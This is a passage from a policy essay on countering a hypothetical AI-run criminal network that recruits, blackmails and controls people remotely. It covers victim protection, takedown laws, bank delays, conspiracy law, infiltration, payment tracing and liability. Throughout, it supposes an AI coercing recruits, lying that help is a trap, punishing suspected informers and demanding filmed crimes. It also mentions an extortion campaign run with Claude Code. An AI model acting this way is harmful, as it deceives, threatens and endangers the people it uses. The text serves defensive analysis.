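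Deciding not to prosecute people doesn't protect them from revenge. Bristow and Lomas describe victims whom the authorities identified and then left without effective protection. Police or social workers had to refer some of them for help again. Leniency worked better in Italy, where it came with a protection program. Such programs are expensive, but an AI with no local enforcers would pose less physical danger than a mafia. Many of its recruits might need only a new phone, secure accounts and somebody to call.

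Recruits also have to believe that calling for help is safe. The Modern Slavery PEC's *Written evidence (MSA0055)* argues that recent British immigration laws are likely to make survivors less willing to support prosecutions. Keeping reports of coercion separate from immigration enforcement would help, though it would mean giving up some immigration cases. An AI running the network would probably tell recruits that any offer of help was a trap, as Kony's commanders did when Uganda offered amnesty. Former recruits who had come forward safely could answer that claim more convincingly than officials.

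### Secrets that do less damage

A blackmailer's hold also weakens if exposure would hurt less. Under America's Take It Down Act, websites and social media platforms that host users' content must remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown within 48 hours. The rule also covers copies and AI-generated fakes, according to a Federal Trade Commission notice reprinted by Hays Post (2026). The FTC takes complaints about platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America.

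Britain passed a similar duty in April 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* summary also mentions court orders to delete such images, and Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) says individuals can face criminal liability for failing to comply. But *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools?* (Dave, 2026) says parts of the Act start on different dates, so the duty may not yet bind platforms.

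These laws limit how widely an image spreads, but they may do little against blackmail. A blackmailer usually needs to reach only a few people, such as a partner or an employer, and can message them directly. Removal also begins only after the image is public. StopNCII, a free service that the FTC notice recommends, can help earlier. It creates a digital fingerprint of an image on the owner's own device, and participating platforms use it to block matching uploads. No published study seems to show whether legal removal or StopNCII makes people less likely to give in to threats. Platforms that have to decide within 48 hours will also sometimes delete lawful images.

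A blackmailer could also switch to a secret that isn't an image, such as an affair or a debt. Employers can then do more than the law to reduce the harm. American security clearance rules count it in employees' favour if they have taken steps to become less vulnerable to pressure, which can include telling a spouse. Other employers could promise similar treatment to staff who report a blackmail attempt. The case for this rests on an analogy with security clearances, and an employer would sometimes have to overlook conduct it would normally punish.

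### Somebody else to talk to

Several people being controlled remotely broke free after one conversation with a bank employee, a relative or the police. Banks are well placed to start such conversations because they see the payment before it leaves. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore went further in July 2025, when its police gained the power to order banks to restrict a person's account if the police believe scammers have deceived that person. The restriction lasts 30 days at first and can be imposed even if the account holder objects. American brokers must ask customers to name a trusted contact and may hold suspicious payments from customers aged 65 or over.

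Delaying a payment is probably less effective at stopping fraud than talking to the victim. Suppose a victim has a 5% chance each day of confiding in someone who recognizes the fraud. A three-day delay would then stop the payment 14% of the time. If a trained employee also calls and has a 50% chance of convincing the victim, the figure rises to 57%.

The evidence is mainly individual rescues, such as that of the Gujarat couple. Banks rarely publish how many victims they questioned and failed to convince. Bank checks mostly burden honest customers, who may need the money for a house or an operation. Singapore's rule also overrides the wishes of competent adults. Callers can adapt by splitting payments, telling victims what to say to the bank, or asking for gold. A software principal could also demand an errand instead of money, leaving no payment for a bank to detect.

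Conversation also works better against lies than against real threats. Someone with a real secret to hide learns from the bank only that help exists, which is useful only if the help is good. Relatives may matter more than banks for teenagers whom gangs recruit by message, since these teenagers often make no large payment that a bank could notice.

### Distrust inside the network

*Conspiracy Theory* (Katyal, 2003) argues that American conspiracy law damages criminal groups even when nobody is convicted. People who agree to commit a crime can be guilty as soon as they agree, and each can be liable for crimes the others commit to further the plan. Prosecutors then offer a much lower sentence to anyone who informs. The threat of the higher sentence discourages people from joining, and the offer of the lower one encourages those who join anyway to inform. Katyal compares this to price discrimination,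 in which a seller charges customers different prices for the same good.

Every member can therefore harm the others by informing on them. Katyal illustrates the effect on cooperation with the Trucking Game, an experiment in which two players have to share a one-lane road to deliver their goods. The players cooperated much less when each had a gate that could block the other. In Katyal's view, the option to inform works like such a gate, because each member knows the others could use it.

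A group that fears informers has to watch its members, tell each of them less and avoid discussion. Watching members costs money and makes the loyal ones resentful. A supervisor who changes sides also takes more information to the police than a courier would. Members who know little about one another's work coordinate badly. If the group kills everyone it suspects, recruits become harder to find, and a member who has already informed has no reason to hold anything back.

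Much of this argument rests on the psychology of ordinary groups and the economics of lawful firms. The leniency experiments with price-fixing cartels support it. Katyal acknowledges that pressure on members to inform can also strengthen a group that defines itself by opposing the law, and that the argument fits lasting enterprises better than single crimes.

Software would avoid some of these problems, because it can monitor people easily and coordinate recruits who know nothing about one another. Recruits who have never met have little trust in each other for defenders to undermine, so defenders would have to make them distrust the software instead. Police could do this by publicizing cases in which a program failed to pay people or exposed them after they obeyed.

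Automated monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose software watches 1,000 recruits, ten of whom are informers, and flags 90% of the informers but also 5% of everyone else. It then flags nine informers and about 50 loyal recruits. If the AI punishes everyone flagged, about 85% of those punished are loyal, which raises *r* in the loyalty condition. If it waits for better evidence, more informers stay in place. Police could exploit this by planting false signs that recruits are informing, but this would be hard to justify because it would endanger coerced people.

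Katyal's proposal of long sentences for joining a conspiracy, with reductions for those who cooperate, also suits willing criminals better than coerced ones. The long sentence gives the software another threat to use against people who never wanted to join, unless they know about the reduction and trust the state to honour it. Katyal's proposal to reduce sentences for information that clears innocent people suits coerced members better. A hired courier could then benefit from showing that another courier had known nothing.

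### Undercover work against a boss nobody meets

Joseph Pistone infiltrated the Bonanno family by gaining its members' personal trust. A network run by software that hires strangers online would be easier to infiltrate. If its vetting stopped nine out of ten fake recruits and police sent fifty, the chance that at least one got in would be over 99%, assuming each attempt was independent.

Software can compare thousands of accounts, so an AI could expose fifty false identities together if the same police unit created them. The AI could also demand a filmed crime as proof of loyalty, much as the Camorra boss demanded a shot. Police officers generally can't commit serious crimes to keep their cover. But this demand would also scare away many ordinary recruits, and the film would become evidence.

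An undercover officer who infiltrated an AI-run network would learn less than Pistone did in the Mafia. Mafiosi gossip and introduce their friends, whereas a recruit working for an AI might see only a few instructions and a payment. Several officers could compare their instructions to work out part of the plan, and an officer who collected a parcel from a real recruit could tell that person how to leave safely. Undercover work would therefore probably be good at finding recruits and stopping particular jobs, but weaker at finding the computer running the AI or the person who started it. This conclusion rests on analogy, because no police force appears to have published an account of an operation against such a network.

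### Workers, money and servers

An AI without robots needs to hire people for physical tasks, so hiring platforms are an obvious place to intervene. They could verify that a human is responsible for every account that posts jobs. Existing rules tend to apply to sellers instead. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires larger online marketplaces to identify traders who sell to consumers. That could include a worker who sells services, but not a consumer who orders an errand.

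Krook discusses proposals to tie every AI agent to a human with a unique ID, and to group each user's agents into a legal entity that could own money and pay fines. An agent could evade this by opening a new account or paying somebody to lend it an identity. Some jobs on RentAHuman already asked people to get around identity checks. Stricter checks would also reduce the privacy of honest customers. There is no evidence yet that they would stop a persistent agent, but they would slow hiring at scale and give police somebody to question.

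Payments leave records that are harder to avoid. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have required cryptocurrency companies to pass on the names of senders and recipients with each transfer. The rules do not cover direct transfers between private wallets, but recruits eventually want money they can spend, and they usually need an exchange or a bank to get it. Tracing payments led to an early arrest in the Gandhinagar case. Tracing will often lead to the least powerful person first, so coerced people could be punished unless police also look for signs of exploitation.

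The EncroChat and ANOM operations show how much police can learn by taking over a communication channel. If an AI ran the network, it would make sense to freeze its money at the same time, because a surviving copy could otherwise resume paying people from another server. Seizing a channel or server can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, because it may carry their private messages.

AI developers can sometimes see misuse before the police do. Anthropic, for example, detected and disclosed the data-extortion campaign run with Claude Code. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health or property and breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a failed blackmail attempt might not qualify. Broader reporting would require companies to examine more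 private conversations, and criminals could switch to models that run on their own computers.

### Liability for users, developers and hired people

Krook proposes new criminal liability for the people around an AI agent. Users would be liable for commonly known risks, even without intent, and it would be a crime to deliberately bypass a model's safeguards. Krook compares such users to keepers of dangerous animals, whom English law can hold responsible for an escape even if they were not careless. The comparison is weakest for an agent that has never misbehaved, since its user may have had no warning. A ban on bypassing safeguards could also apply to researchers who do it to find flaws. Neither rule helps if nobody can identify the user.

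Krook wants courts to judge an AI developer's intentions by its systems and policies, an approach that exists in Australian law. A developer that released an agent with hardly any testing could be guilty of recklessness even if no single employee was. Krook also proposes liability without fault for harm to society as a whole, as with chemical leaks. Developers may reply that they can't foresee everything an agent will do, and that two decades of research have not eliminated ways around safeguards. Liability without fault would still give them a reason to spend more on safety, but it might also discourage useful products, and it would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer whose model anyone can download.

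British law has since moved partway toward Krook's proposal. According to Kingsley Napley (2026), the Crime and Policing Act makes a company liable for any crime that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. That doesn't help if no manager committed one. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, which is much narrower than Krook's proposal. The Act also makes it a crime to exploit children for criminal purposes, which The Children's Society's *Explaining the new law on child criminal exploitation* calls the first major change in this area for over a decade. That offence could apply to a human recruiter, but not to a program.

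Krook's proposals for hired people are the riskiest for defenders. At present, someone is liable as an accomplice only if they know the essential facts of the crime. Krook suggests a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, such as questioning a request to accept a huge transfer, and strict liability for well-known risks. This might make people refuse suspicious jobs, but someone who had already done one would have more to fear from the police, and the software could use that fear to demand another. A safer version would excuse people who promptly report a suspicious job, even if they have already carried it out.
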